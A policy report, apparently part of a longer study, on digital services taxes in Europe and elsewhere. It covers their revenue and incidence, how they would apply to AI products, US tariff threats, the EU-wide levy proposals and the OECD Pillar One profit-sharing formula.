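The British tax raised £380 million in 2021–22, £808 million in 2024–25 and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026), £944 million in 2025–26. CCIA (2026), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, calls the latest figure nearly 10% more than the $866 million France raised in 2024, but it seems to be comparing pounds with dollars. In dollars, the British tax raised about 50% more. Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025), in *Navigating the Amazon*, put Spain's 2022 receipts at €279 million, the lowest of the four countries they studied.

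| Tax | Rate | Services covered | Start | Latest annual receipts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | Targeted advertising, platforms that connect users | 2019 | $866 million (2024) | In force |
| United Kingdom | 2% | Social media, search engines, marketplaces and related advertising | April 2020 | £944 million (2025–26) | In force as an interim tax |
| Italy | 3% | Advertising, platforms that connect users, user data | January 2020 | More than €279 million (2022) | In force |
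| Spain | 3% | Advertising, platforms that connect users, user data | January 2021 | €279 million (2022) | In force |
| Austria | 5% | Online advertising | January 2020 | — | In force |
| India (equalisation levy) | 2% | All digital services and online sales of goods, foreign sellers only | April 2020 | — | Repealed August 2024 |

Hebous and colleagues calculate that DSTs raise less than 0.1% of total tax revenue in most countries that have them. A few companies pay most of the tax. In 2020–21, 18 business groups paid the British tax, and five of them paid about 90% of it.

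Britain has promised to drop its DST once countries agree on how to share taxing rights globally, and Canada has already repealed its own. India also had an older levy on payments for digital advertising, which worked more like a withholding tax and ended in April 2025. French deputies adopted Cazeneuve, Cormier-Bouligeon and colleagues' *Amendement No I-655* (2025), which would have doubled the DST rate to 6% and raised the worldwide threshold to €2 billion. The rate was still 3% when Hebous and colleagues published their comparison in July 2026.

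### Who ends up paying

Large technology companies have openly passed the tax on to customers. Google adds a surcharge to advertisers' bills, currently 2% for advertisements shown in the UK and 5% in Austria. In France it has charged 2%, less than the 3% tax, but Google's *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360* announces an increase to 3% in January 2027 for that advertising product. Amazon adds a fee to some of its charges to sellers in the UK, France, Italy and Spain. The Tax Foundation reports that Apple passed on the UK tax too.

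Meta, which owns Facebook, absorbed the taxes for longer. In July 2026 it introduced fees of 2% to 5% in six countries, according to The Keyword's *Meta to Charge Advertisers Location Fees in Six Countries*. Each fee equals the DST rate in that country.

A platform that adds a surcharge to cover the tax may still bear the cost itself. Google and Meta sell much of their advertising by auction, and an advertiser willing to pay $100 in total might bid about $98 if it knows a 2% fee will be added. The platform then collects the fee but receives a lower price. Amazon's fees are better evidence that customers bear the tax, because Amazon sets them itself.

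Langenmayr and Muddasani compared the fees Amazon charged independent sellers for storing, packing and delivering goods in France, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and Germany, which has no DST, from December 2017 to February 2022. In the 2025 version of their paper, fees rose on average by about half the amount of the tax. Amazon passed on the whole tax in France and Spain and more than the whole tax in Britain, while the small increase in Italy could have been chance. The later version (Langenmayr and Muddasani 2026) concludes that fees rose by roughly the full amount of the tax in most countries.

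They then looked at what shoppers paid. Amazon sells many products itself and also delivers identical products for independent sellers, but the DST applies only to the fees it charges those sellers. After the tax began, the independent sellers' prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6% compared with Amazon's own. In France, this was €0.25 to €0.53 on a typical product. Outside Italy, the extra amount shoppers paid was 1.1 to 2.7 times the tax Amazon paid. In Italy, it was 0.2 to 1.1 times the tax.

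Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that shoppers paid more than the tax because sellers rounded their prices up or because Amazon also raised other fees. Some of the increase may have had other causes, since the British tax began early in the pandemic. The comparison with Amazon's own prices removes changes that affected both Amazon and independent sellers, but not those that affected only independent sellers. A test using books makes the result more convincing. French and Spanish law fixes the price of new books, and the study found no effect on book prices in those countries but clear increases for other products. In Britain, where sellers can set book prices freely, prices rose for both.

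Other, weaker evidence points the same way. A French study from before the tax began predicted that consumers would bear 55% of it, businesses using the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies only 5%. Using data on trade between countries from 2005 to 2023, Hebous and colleagues found that imports of digital services fell relative to imports of other services after a country introduced a DST. This fits higher prices for users, though the researchers say it does not show exactly who bears the tax.

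A tax on AI services might raise prices more than a tax on advertising does. Showing one more advertisement costs a platform almost nothing, so the price that was most profitable before the tax may still be the most profitable afterwards. But an AI company has to pay for the computing power used to answer each question. If a chatbot costs $10 a month to run for each user and competition keeps the price at $10, a 3% tax raises the price to $10.31, because the company needs $10 left after tax to cover its costs. A developer with large profits could absorb the tax more easily than one that already loses money.

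If the example company passed on the whole tax and its sales volume did not change, Country M would collect about $62 million, all of it from its own residents through higher prices. The country would gain little compared with raising VAT on the same services, and businesses could not reclaim the DST as they can VAT. The tax can also build up when several companies in a chain owe it. In a simplified travel example in *Taxing the Matchmakers*, Cole calculates that a 3% DST takes about 39% of the companies' combined income.

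### Do DSTs single out American companies?

The US government concluded in January 2021 that the British DST was unreasonable or discriminatory, and it has threatened tariffs on countries that keep such taxes. Defenders of the taxes answer that the thresholds are the same for companies of any nationality. The French law, for example, applies to companies "regardless of their place of establishment".

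The British figures partly support both sides. Of the 51 groups within the tax's scope, 32 were American, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Digital Services Tax Mainly Hits US Companies, Data Shows* (2025). Of the 25 that paid in 2023–24, 18 were American. In 2025–26 the number of payers rose to 32, and a larger share of them were from outside the US, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026). But these counts probably understate the American share of the revenue, because a few groups pay most of the tax and the largest search engines, social networks and marketplaces in Britain are American.

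Michel, in *Foreign Digital Services Taxes Are Bad, but the Alternatives Are Worse*, argues that the choice of services and company sizes serves as a proxy for nationality. The worldwide revenue threshold is hard to defend against this criticism. A British marketplace that earns £400 million a year, entirely at home, owes no digital services tax. A foreign marketplace with only £30 million of British revenue but £600 million worldwide owes 2% of £5 million, or £100,000. Governments say the thresholds spare small firms the cost of complying, but a company with £400 million of revenue can afford that cost.

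The list of services is easier to defend. The British tax leaves out streaming and cloud services, as TaxWatch, a British group that scrutinises tax policy, points out. A government that mainly wanted to hit American companies would hardly have exempted cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google are strong.

The European taxes apply the same rules to companies of every nationality but fall mostly on American ones, mainly because those companies dominate the taxed markets. The worldwide threshold makes the imbalance worse. India's 2020 levy openly discriminated against foreigners, though not Americans in particular, because it applied only to foreign suppliers. Nepal's current DST does the same. A DST on AI would probably also fall mostly on American companies, since they lead the market.

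### Five AI products under existing laws

The most common list of taxed services covers advertising, marketplaces and user data. Britain uses a different list, and a few countries use much broader ones, so the same AI product can be taxable in one country and exempt in another.

A chatbot subscription is not among the services that digital services taxes commonly cover. The French law, as worded in French Business Law's *Article 299 of the French General Tax Code*, covers an interface that lets users "contact and interact with other users", but a person who talks to a chatbot interacts with a model, not another user. The law also exempts interfaces whose main purpose is to supply digital content, and a chatbot's answers may count as such content. If the chatbot let users buy from independent sellers and the developer took a commission, that commission could be taxed because it would closely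 resemble marketplace revenue.

In Britain, the subscription is taxable only if the chatbot counts as a search engine. The Finance Act does not define the term, but HMRC's *DST16200* describes a search engine as a service "whose core purpose" is to let people search the internet for webpages or information. A chatbot that also writes letters and computer code probably does not meet that description, though this is less clear than it used to be. In August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online risks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. That decision does not concern tax or bind Britain, but it shows that a regulator can put a chatbot in the same category as Google Search.

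If HMRC took a similar view, it would not have to tax the whole subscription. Under the Finance Act, when revenue comes from a search engine and something else, a "just and reasonable" share counts as search revenue. Suppose Country M had the British rules and treated a quarter of the example company's sales, or $500 million, as search revenue. The company would subtract the allowance and owe 2% of the rest, or about $9 million.

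Neither the common list nor the British one covers the access to AI models that developers buy for their own software, usually by the token. The developer pays for computing and a model's output, with no advertisement or marketplace involved, even if the finished product has millions of users in the country. The company that sells that product may owe a DST if it runs a marketplace or shows advertising, but the AI company does not.

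Advertising in a chatbot fits the common list most clearly. The French law covers advertisements targeted with data about the user, including data collected while the person is using the service. A hotel advertisement that a chatbot shows to someone because they are planning a trip to Rome would normally qualify, but an advertisement shown to every user would not. Britain taxes advertising only if it is connected to social media, a search engine or a marketplace, so the result again depends on how HMRC classifies the chatbot.

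An AI company with €30 billion in subscription revenue and €700 million in advertising revenue would owe France nothing, because only the advertising counts toward the tax's €750 million threshold. AI companies that are new to advertising could therefore avoid the tax for years, while Google, which is already above the threshold, would pay from the first chatbot advertisement it sold.

An AI search engine fits the British list well. HMRC describes search results as usually appearing as a list of links "or other information", which could include written answers. All revenue connected with a search engine is taxable, so paid subscriptions would count as well as advertising. Under the common list, only the advertising would count, because a search engine does not connect its users with one another.

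Neither the common list nor the British one includes cloud computing, so a developer that rents chips from Microsoft, or a bank that runs an open-weight model on Amazon's servers, creates no DST liability in most of Europe. Türkiye is an exception and taxes certain cloud services at 5%, falling to 2.5% in January 2027. Nepal charges foreign suppliers 2% on all digital services once their sales there exceed about €12,000, and this category is broad enough to cover all five AI products.

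| AI product | Common list | British list | Nepal's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | No | Only if the chatbot counts as a search engine | Probably yes |
| Access sold to developers | No | No | Probably yes |
| Advertising in a chatbot | Yes, if it uses data about the user | Only if the chatbot is a search engine, social network or marketplace | Probably yes |
| AI search engine | Advertising only | Yes, including subscriptions | Probably yes |
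| Cloud computing | No | No | Probably yes |

The $60 million in the earlier calculation therefore depends on a law that most countries do not have. If advertising made up a tenth of the example company's sales and the rest came from subscriptions and developers, Country M would collect 3% of $200 million, or $6 million, under the common list. If the company sold no advertising, Country M would collect nothing. AI could also shrink revenue from existing DSTs. A country with a 3% tax loses $3 million for every $100 million that moves from search advertising to chatbot subscriptions. The growth in British receipts suggests this has not happened on a large scale so far.

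None of the nine digital services taxes (DSTs) that Hebous and colleagues compared lists AI as a taxable service. The 3% tax for the EU budget that leaders began negotiating in November 2026 doesn't either; it covers advertising, marketplaces and user data (Stanciuc, 2026). The recent proposals that do mention AI, such as Casar's 3% charge on revenue from AI services, are mostly American and separate from DSTs. Ramzanali likewise lists an AI revenue tax, a token tax and a DST as different options.

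A country could add AI services to its list of taxed services, but Hebous and colleagues warn that broad lists are harder to define and tax more of what businesses buy from one another. Listing only chatbots would be simpler, but it would miss AI companies' sales to developers.

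## US tariff threats and European vetoes against digital taxes

Because digital services taxes (DSTs) fall mostly on American companies, the US government has treated them as a trade dispute since 2019 and threatened tariffs on exports from countries that adopt them. Canada and India have given up their taxes, while Britain and France have kept theirs. An EU-wide tax faces a second obstacle because it normally needs the consent of all 27 governments, and none has passed in more than eight years of attempts.

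### From investigation to tariff

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States retaliate against foreign practices that hurt its trade. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's trade negotiator, opens an investigation, asks the other government for talks and invites public comments. It then decides whether the practice breaks a trade agreement, or is "unjustifiable," "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigations* (2020). If so, USTR proposes a penalty, hears objections and makes a final decision. It generally has a year to complete the process.

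A practice can be "unreasonable" without breaking any international rule. The same office investigates, decides the case and chooses the penalty. Other countries can challenge the tariffs at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but its appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

US tariffs imposed in response to a digital tax usually fall on companies that have nothing to do with the dispute. If a country taxes search advertising, for example, the tariffs may apply to the cheese and handbags it sells to Americans. Those exporters then have a reason to lobby their own government against the tax.

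### The French case

USTR opened its investigation of France in July 2019, shortly before the French DST became law. In December it found the tax discriminatory and proposed tariffs of up to 100% on French goods worth $2.4 billion a year. The goods included dairy products, sparkling wine, cosmetics, handbags and porcelain. USTR also considered fees or restrictions on French services.

At the end of January 2020, France agreed to suspend the tax for the rest of the year while countries negotiated at the OECD. USTR still had to decide by July how to respond to the tax. It chose a 25% tariff on about $1.3 billion of imports, or 2.2% of what the United States bought from France, and delayed it for up to 180 days. USTR had dropped sparkling wine and dairy products from the list, leaving only certain cosmetics, soaps and leather goods.

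The tariff would have cost about $325 million a year if imports had stayed the same. A 2021 Congressional Research Service update explains that USTR considered the value of the transactions France taxed and the amount of tax involved when it set the penalty. The penalty was therefore roughly proportional to the tax.

France resumed collecting its digital services tax in December 2020. USTR suspended the tariffs on 6 January 2021, the day they were due to start, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Digital Services Tax USTR Pauses Section 301 Duties on Products of France*. French exporters never paid the tariffs, and the threat had delayed collection of the tax by less than a year.

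### The truce of 2021

In June 2020 USTR opened investigations of ten more trading partners that had adopted or were considering DSTs. USTR (2021) concluded that the taxes of Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom discriminated against American companies and were inconsistent with the principles of international taxation. It dropped the cases against Brazil, the Czech Republic, Indonesia and the EU, none of which had introduced a tax.

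That June, USTR announced 25% tariffs on goods from the six countries and immediately suspended them, according to the fishing-industry news site Saving Seafood (2021). Announcing the tariffs just before the one-year deadline kept them available as a threat while the OECD talks continued.

In October 2021, after governments agreed on the outline of Pillar One, the United States made a deal with Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. These countries could keep their DSTs until Pillar One replaced them, but would give companies a credit for part of what they paid in the meantime. If a company paid €30 million in DST over a period when Pillar One would have charged it €20 million, it could subtract the extra €10 million from its later Pillar One tax. In return, USTR ended its tariff actions against the five countries in November. Turkey and India accepted similar terms, according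 to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 301 Investigation Digital Services Taxes*. In the wider OECD talks, governments promised not to introduce new DSTs for about two years.

This standstill depended on Pillar One taking effect soon. It did not, the deal with the European countries expired in June 2024, and those countries kept collecting their taxes.

### Canada and India give way

Canada tired of the standstill before the Europeans did, and in 2023 it refused to extend its promise. In 2024 it introduced a 3% DST that applied to revenue from 2022 onward. The first payments, covering several years, were due on 30 June 2025.

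In February 2025, President Trump told his officials to consider a Section 301 investigation of Canada and a complaint under the North American trade agreement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*. He used neither. On 27 June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax, and two days later Prime Minister Mark Carney's government withdrew it. The talks resumed, but on 1 August Trump raised a tariff on some Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

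India ended its 2% levy on foreign digital companies in August 2024, after businesses complained that its scope was unclear and compliance was a burden. It ended its older 6% levy on digital advertising on 1 April 2025, while it was seeking a trade deal and Trump was about to announce tariffs on most of the world. The timing suggests that the tariffs influenced the second decision more than the first. Many Indian goods nevertheless faced American tariffs of 50% by the end of August 2025, half of which Trump imposed because India was buying Russian oil.

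### What Canada stood to gain and lose

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer had expected the DST to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or roughly US$1 billion a year. Canada sold the United States about US$410 billion of goods in 2024. If Canadian exporters bore the whole cost of a tariff on all those goods and sold as much as before, a 0.25% tariff would cost them about as much each year as the DST was expected to raise. A 10% tariff would cost them US$41 billion.

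| Tariff on all Canadian goods | Cost if exporters bear all of it | Cost if exporters bear a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2.5% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $41 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 25% | $103 billion | $10.3 billion |

Exporters rarely bear the whole cost of a tariff. The American importer pays it to US customs, and the exporter loses money only if it cuts its price or sells less. Economists who studied the US tariffs of 2018 and 2019 found that American buyers bore nearly all of the cost. If Canadian exporters bore a tenth of the cost, a tariff of about 2.5% would cost them $1 billion. The table leaves out lost sales, so a lower tariff would be enough. Lost sales matter most at very high rates, and a 100% tariff would stop much of the trade.

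The $1 billion also overstates Canada's gain. If technology companies passed half of the DST on to Canadian advertisers and shoppers, foreigners would have contributed only $500 million.

The calculation also assumes the tariff is certain. If a 10% tariff would cost Canada $4.1 billion, keeping a tax worth $1 billion makes sense only when the chance of the tariff is below about one in four. Carney had good reason to take the threat seriously, because Trump had already put large tariffs on Canadian goods at considerable cost to American buyers. He had done so even though such a threat looks irrational for the United States, whose own buyers would pay about $37 billion so that its technology companies could save $1 billion.

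A government that drops one tax under pressure may face demands to drop other policies. This risk is harder to calculate, but Canada's experience after June 2025 suggests that it is real. Even so, on these figures Canada was probably right to withdraw the tax, because three-quarters of its goods exports went to the United States and the tax would have raised too little to justify much risk to them.

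### Why Britain and others kept their taxes

Britain sends only about a sixth of its goods exports to the United States, so it has less to lose than Canada. Its DST also raises nearly £1 billion a year. Britain's May 2025 trade deal with Trump left the tax in place.

The British government originally argued that the old rules had created "a misalignment between the place where profits are taxed" and the place where value arises, as quoted in ABC News' *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (2026). It argued that users in Britain help create that value, for instance by posting and writing reviews, so Britain should be able to tax some of it.

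EU membership also protects France, Italy, Spain and Austria. The United States can put a tariff on French goods alone, as it planned to in 2020, but the EU conducts trade policy for all its members and could retaliate as a bloc. Since 2023, a law against economic coercion has let the EU restrict a foreign country's goods, services or investment. A large majority of governments can trigger the law, so a single state cannot stop the EU from defending a French tax, though it could veto an EU-wide digital tax.

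The Trump administration has also threatened European services. In December 2025, USTR raised the possibility of fees or restrictions on them and named companies including SAP, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral. Transport Topics reported that officials were preparing a Section 301 investigation. This kind of penalty matters for an AI tax because it could fall on a European competitor of the taxed companies. Congress had also considered a retaliatory tax, known as Section 899, but dropped it in 2025.

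These governments may have become bolder because the United States has threatened tariffs over their DSTs on and off since 2019 but has not yet collected a tariff imposed specifically over a DST.

### The threat of a 100% tariff

In April 2026, Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" over its digital services tax. That month, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said he had Section 301 actions "in draft" against several countries' digital trade barriers (Hubacker 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*).

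On 26 June, Trump widened the threat. He wrote that European countries were close to introducing new DSTs and that any country that imposed one would "immediately be met with a 100% TARIFF" on all its goods. The tariff would override existing trade deals. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, the EU had given final approval to such a deal only the day before. The deal caps American tariffs on most European goods at 15% and does not cover DSTs.

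The 2020 tariff on France would have applied a 25% rate to 2.2% of American imports from the country. The new threat covered about 45 times as large a share of a country's trade at four times the rate. The post did not link the tariff to the revenue a tax raised, so a country that collected $60 million from AI companies would face the same tariff as one that collected $6 billion.

It is unclear how Trump could carry this out immediately. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he had imposed under emergency economic powers, which had allowed him to act within days. White House officials said they would rely on Section 301, according to *签了协议也没用？* (龙, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Section 301 sets no maximum rate, but it requires an investigation first. The investigation into France's digital tax took five months to reach a finding, and the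 tariff decision took another seven. Faster laws cap the rate. One allows up to 15% for 150 days, and another, from 1930, allows up to 50%. A 100% tariff is therefore legally possible, but probably only after months of procedure, during which the two sides could negotiate.

It is also unclear whether the threat covers existing taxes, because Trump wrote about countries that were about to introduce a DST. By then, roughly half of the OECD's European members had proposed, announced or adopted one, according to a Tax Foundation count in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, called such taxes legitimate and promised to respond "swiftly and decisively" to any retaliation.

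By early December 2026, the United States did not appear to have imposed any tariff over a digital services tax or opened a new investigation into one. It has used Section 301 for other disputes. In March USTR began two investigations covering 59 countries and the EU. Townsend, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity to Comment on Foreign Trade Practices with New Tariffs Looming*, expected these to lead to tariffs that would replace lost ones. In July Trump announced an investigation of the EU over its fines on technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). In November USTR (2026) found against 14 economies for having too much manufacturing capacity.

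Countries with old DSTs have gone five months without the threatened tariff, which suggests they can keep those taxes. But once the administration has imposed a tariff on a country for another reason, it can offer to lower that tariff if the country repeals its DST, without holding a DST investigation. A country that introduced a new tax on AI would be in a weaker position than Britain or France, since the June threat was plainly aimed at new taxes.

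If Congress passed a revenue tax on AI such as Casar's, USTR would find it harder to call a similar foreign tax unreasonable. It could still object if the foreign tax had thresholds that exempted local companies.

### The veto on European taxes

The EU could remove some of the risk for individual countries by introducing a single tax in all 27 member states. But under the EU treaties, any member state can veto a tax law. If the money goes into the EU budget, each state must also approve the new source of revenue under its constitution, usually by a vote in parliament. The EU avoided the need for unanimity on its 2022 windfall tax on energy companies by using an emergency procedure, but governments would struggle to describe the untaxed profits of Google or OpenAI as a sudden emergency.

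The Commission proposed the first EU-wide DST in March 2018, a 3% tax on the services that most national DSTs now cover. It expected the tax to raise about €5 billion a year for national treasuries. France was the strongest supporter. Germany hesitated, partly because it feared American tariffs on cars, and the two countries then suggested taxing only advertising. Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland still rejected the plan in March 2019. Supporters turned to the OECD talks, and France, Italy, Austria and Spain introduced their own taxes.

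The second attempt began in 2020, when EU leaders agreed to borrow for a pandemic recovery fund and asked the Commission to propose new sources of revenue, including a digital levy, to help repay the debt. The Commission planned to publish its proposal for the levy in July 2021 but shelved it that month after the US government warned that the levy could upset the OECD negotiations, which had just reached an outline agreement.

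In July 2025 the Commission proposed the Corporate Resource for Europe (CORE), a tax that did not single out technology companies. It would have charged every company with more than €100 million of net turnover a fixed yearly amount, rising in steps from €100,000 to €750,000. The Commission expected it to raise €6.8 billion a year. CORE was one of five new revenue sources meant to raise around €58 billion a year in total, according to Global Redistribution Advocates.

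CORE was hard to call anti-American, and it would have applied to an AI developer regardless of what it sold. But it would have taken very little from the largest companies. A company with €100 million in turnover would have paid 0.1% of it, while one with €40 billion would have paid less than 0.002%. The charge also didn't depend on profit, so a supermarket chain with thin margins would have owed as much as a software company with the same turnover. European businesses opposed the proposal.

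| Proposal | Companies covered | Expected revenue a year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% DST (2018) | Over €750 million in turnover worldwide and €50 million in taxable EU revenue | About €5 billion | Four states refused in 2019 |
| Digital levy (2021) | — | — | Commission shelved it before publication |
| CORE (2025) | Over €100 million in turnover | €6.8 billion | Costa's plan replaced it |
| 3% DST for the EU budget (2026) | Over €750 million in turnover worldwide and €50 million in EU digital revenue | €5.9 billion | No agreement at the November summit |

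### Costa's 3% tax

António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' meetings as president of the European Council, revived the DST on 21 November 2026 while seeking a compromise on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. His plan cut the Commission's proposed budget by about a tenth to please governments that wanted to pay less, and replaced CORE with a digital levy, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026).

Companies would pay 3% of what they earn in the EU by showing advertisements online, running marketplaces and selling data about their users. The Commission's forecast is €5.9 billion a year, which implies about €197 billion of taxable revenue. Over seven years the tax would bring in €41 billion, a little over 2% of Costa's €1.78 trillion budget.

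For AI companies, this would mainly be a tax on advertising. If the example company sold $10 billion a year in the EU and a tenth of that was advertising, it would owe $30 million, compared with $300 million if the list covered everything it sells. The French tax counts only listed services towards its worldwide threshold, whereas Costa's plan, as Stanciuc describes it, counts a company's whole turnover. Under Costa's plan, an AI developer with €30 billion in subscriptions and a new advertising business would therefore pay as soon as its digital revenue in the EU passed €50 million.

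The EU tax would come on top of national ones. France and the EU could each tax an advertisement shown in France at 3%, so €100 million of advertising would yield €6 million in tax. France could lower or abolish its own tax to avoid this, but it would then lose revenue to the EU budget.

### The case for each side

The US government argues that DSTs unfairly target American companies and hurt consumers. *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the State Department repeated this argument before the November summit. USTR also objects that DSTs depart from the usual rules, which tax profit, and only where a company has a taxable presence. European governments adopted DSTs because they think those rules are out of date.

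The industry group CCIA accepts that the EU tax would treat all nationalities alike on paper, but argues that American companies would pay most of it and that it would also catch European retailers and media companies that depend on advertising. Daniel Friedlaender, who heads its European office, called the tax the "opposite message" to the one the EU should send if it wants investment in technology. He also argued that national DSTs have ended up costing European sellers, app developers and advertisers. The evidence on Amazon's fees supports him, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the tax is an attack on American companies, because Amazon bears less of the tax when Europeans pay more of it. Eleven trade associations have also warned of American retaliation.

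European defenders reply that the tax applies to "all large companies, regardless of their origin", as a Commission spokesperson quoted by ABC News put it. Some EU diplomats told reporters that the companies gain enormously from the EU's single market and pay too little tax in return. They also said that the United States does not put European interests first when it makes economic policy. This last argument is more about bargaining than fairness, but Trump's tariffs may have strengthened it the most, because governments that expect tariffs anyway have less reason to give up a tax to avoid them.

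### The November summit

EU leaders met in Brussels on 26 November to discuss the budget and broke up early the next morning without a deal. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the digital tax had gathered "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). Kitson lists Spain, Denmark, Italy and France among the supporters of digital taxes and describes Germany as open to the idea. Denmark was one of the four states that blocked the 2018 plan, so positions can change.

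Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland were reluctant about the tax before the summit. At the meeting, the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, objected that it would make Europe less competitive, and Luxembourg's Luc Frieden warned of an American backlash, as Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) reported in *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding*. Either Ireland or Luxembourg can veto the tax, though together they have little more than 1% of the EU's population.

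Ireland could also lose tax revenue, because several American technology companies run their European business from there. If one of them sold €10 billion of advertising from Ireland to customers in the rest of the EU, it would owe €300 million under Costa's plan. If it could deduct that amount from its Irish profits, which Ireland taxes at 15% for large groups, the Irish treasury would lose €45 million, even if no company moved its offices elsewhere.

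The summit failed mainly because leaders disagreed about the size of the budget, cuts to farm and regional funding, and how to share the cost of a loan to Ukraine, not because of the tax. Since the tax is part of a larger package, Ireland and other doubtful governments might accept it in exchange for something they want more, but disputes over the rest of the package could also delay it.

They will meet again on 17 and 18 December. A deal by then would allow them to pass the legislation in 2027 and start the new budget in January 2028. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reported serious doubt that they would reach a deal in time. President Emmanuel Macron has said he could not conclude the talks close to France's presidential election in April and May 2027, so if they fail in December, his successor would have to take over the talks in the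 second half of that year.

Until the EU agrees on a common tax, its members can tax AI services under their own laws without Ireland's consent. But a country that does so alone is easier for the United States to threaten with tariffs. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so a tariff on all of them would raise prices for American buyers across the economy. A tariff on one small member state's exports would cost Americans very little.

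## The OECD plan to share out profits and set a minimum rate

An agreement that included the United States would let countries tax AI companies without risking American tariffs. In October 2021 more than 130 countries accepted the outline of one negotiated at the OECD. The first part, Pillar One, would have replaced digital services taxes (DSTs) with a shared right to tax the largest multinationals, but it never took effect. The second part, Pillar Two, is a 15% minimum tax, but American companies are now exempt from most of it.

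### A formula for sharing profit

Negotiators call the profit that Pillar One would reallocate "Amount A". The detailed rules come from the OECD's *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, a draft treaty published in October 2023. It covers groups with more than €20 billion (roughly $23 billion) in yearly revenue and a profit margin above 10%. For each group, the basic calculation is:

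Profit a country may tax = 25% × (worldwide profit − 10% of worldwide revenue) × the country's share of worldwide sales

Profit up to 10% of revenue stays under the existing rules. The rest, known as residual profit, is a crude measure of economic rent because it depends on a company's sales and ignores how much money investors put in.

The example company has a profit of $8 billion on revenue of $40 billion. Subtracting 10% of revenue leaves $4 billion of residual profit, and a quarter of that, $1 billion, becomes taxable in the countries where the company has customers. Country M accounts for 5% of sales, so it may tax $50 million of that profit. At a 25% rate, it collects $12.5 million.

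Country M would get a share of the profits if the company had sales of at least €1 million there, even without an office. The threshold would be €250,000 if Country M's economy were smaller than €40 billion. Sales of most services count in the country where customers use them, so chatbot subscriptions and model access sold to developers would be included, although most DSTs leave them out.

Country M would collect about $12 million. A typical digital services tax (DST) would raise $6 million if a tenth of the company's sales were advertising, while a 3% tax on all the company's sales would raise $60 million.

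Amount A would cost the company much less than a DST because the home country would have to give up its own tax on the reallocated profit. At a 21% rate, the home country would lose $10.5 million on the $50 million reallocated to Country M. The company would pay only $2 million more in total, so it would have little reason to raise its prices. Across all companies, Amount A would move about $200 billion of profit a year to market countries and raise total tax revenue by $17 billion to $32 billion, according to a 2023 estimate reported by the accountants' body ICAEW. Revenue would rise if the profit moved, on average, from countries with low tax rates to countries with higher ones.

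In a loss-making year, Amount A is zero. Country M might also have to wait several years after the company became profitable, because a group that has not recently qualified must pass two further tests. Its margin must have exceeded 10% in at least two of the previous four years, and its average margin over five years must exceed 10%. If the example company lost $8 billion in each of three years and then earned $8 billion a year on the same sales, it would first pass both tests in its fourth profitable year. The treaty also lets companies deduct earlier losses, but by then the company's profits would have cancelled them out.

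### Which AI companies would qualify

Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have revenue far above the threshold and margins well over 10%, so Amount A would cover them. Amazon is less certain to be covered because its retail business has thin margins. The treaty has special rules for a large, profitable division that a group reports separately in its accounts, and these might cover Amazon's cloud business even in a year when the whole group's margin was too low.

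Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 puts it on course to pass €20 billion for the year, but it is making a loss. Most of that loss comes from changes in the value of financing instruments, which the treaty does not count, but the remaining loss of about $8 billion would still keep the company outside Amount A. OpenAI is also unprofitable. If either company made its first large profit next year, the tests for newcomers would probably delay Amount A's application to it for some years.

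Amount A would therefore apply to chip makers and cloud companies before developers, and Country M might get little of the resulting tax. Revenue from a chip counts in the country where the finished server reaches its final customer, usually a data-centre operator. If people in Country M use a chatbot that runs on Nvidia chips in Texas, the chip revenue counts as American. Revenue from renting those chips to a developer would probably count where the developer works. Country M would benefit mainly from products that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta sell or show directly to people there.

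### Why the treaty stalled

The treaty would make its members stop collecting nine existing taxes, including the DSTs of France, Britain, Italy, Spain and Austria. A member that kept such a tax or introduced a new one would lose its share of Amount A. This was one of the main attractions of the deal for the American government, but it reduced the gain for countries with a DST. Country M would gain from the exchange if its DST raised $6 million from the example company, but lose if a broader DST raised $60 million.

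These rules would also limit new taxes on AI. The treaty defines a DST as a tax that depends on where customers are, that a government treats as outside its tax treaties, and that applies only to foreign companies, either openly or through thresholds that exclude local ones. A 3% tax on AI revenue with a high threshold could easily meet that definition. But the treaty exempts general taxes that charge a fixed amount per unit, so it might allow a tax per million tokens.

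Brazil, Colombia and India objected to parts of the draft, mainly a rule that reduces a country's share of Amount A if the group already reports substantial profit there. India also objected to the rule that would stop members from withdrawing for the first five years.

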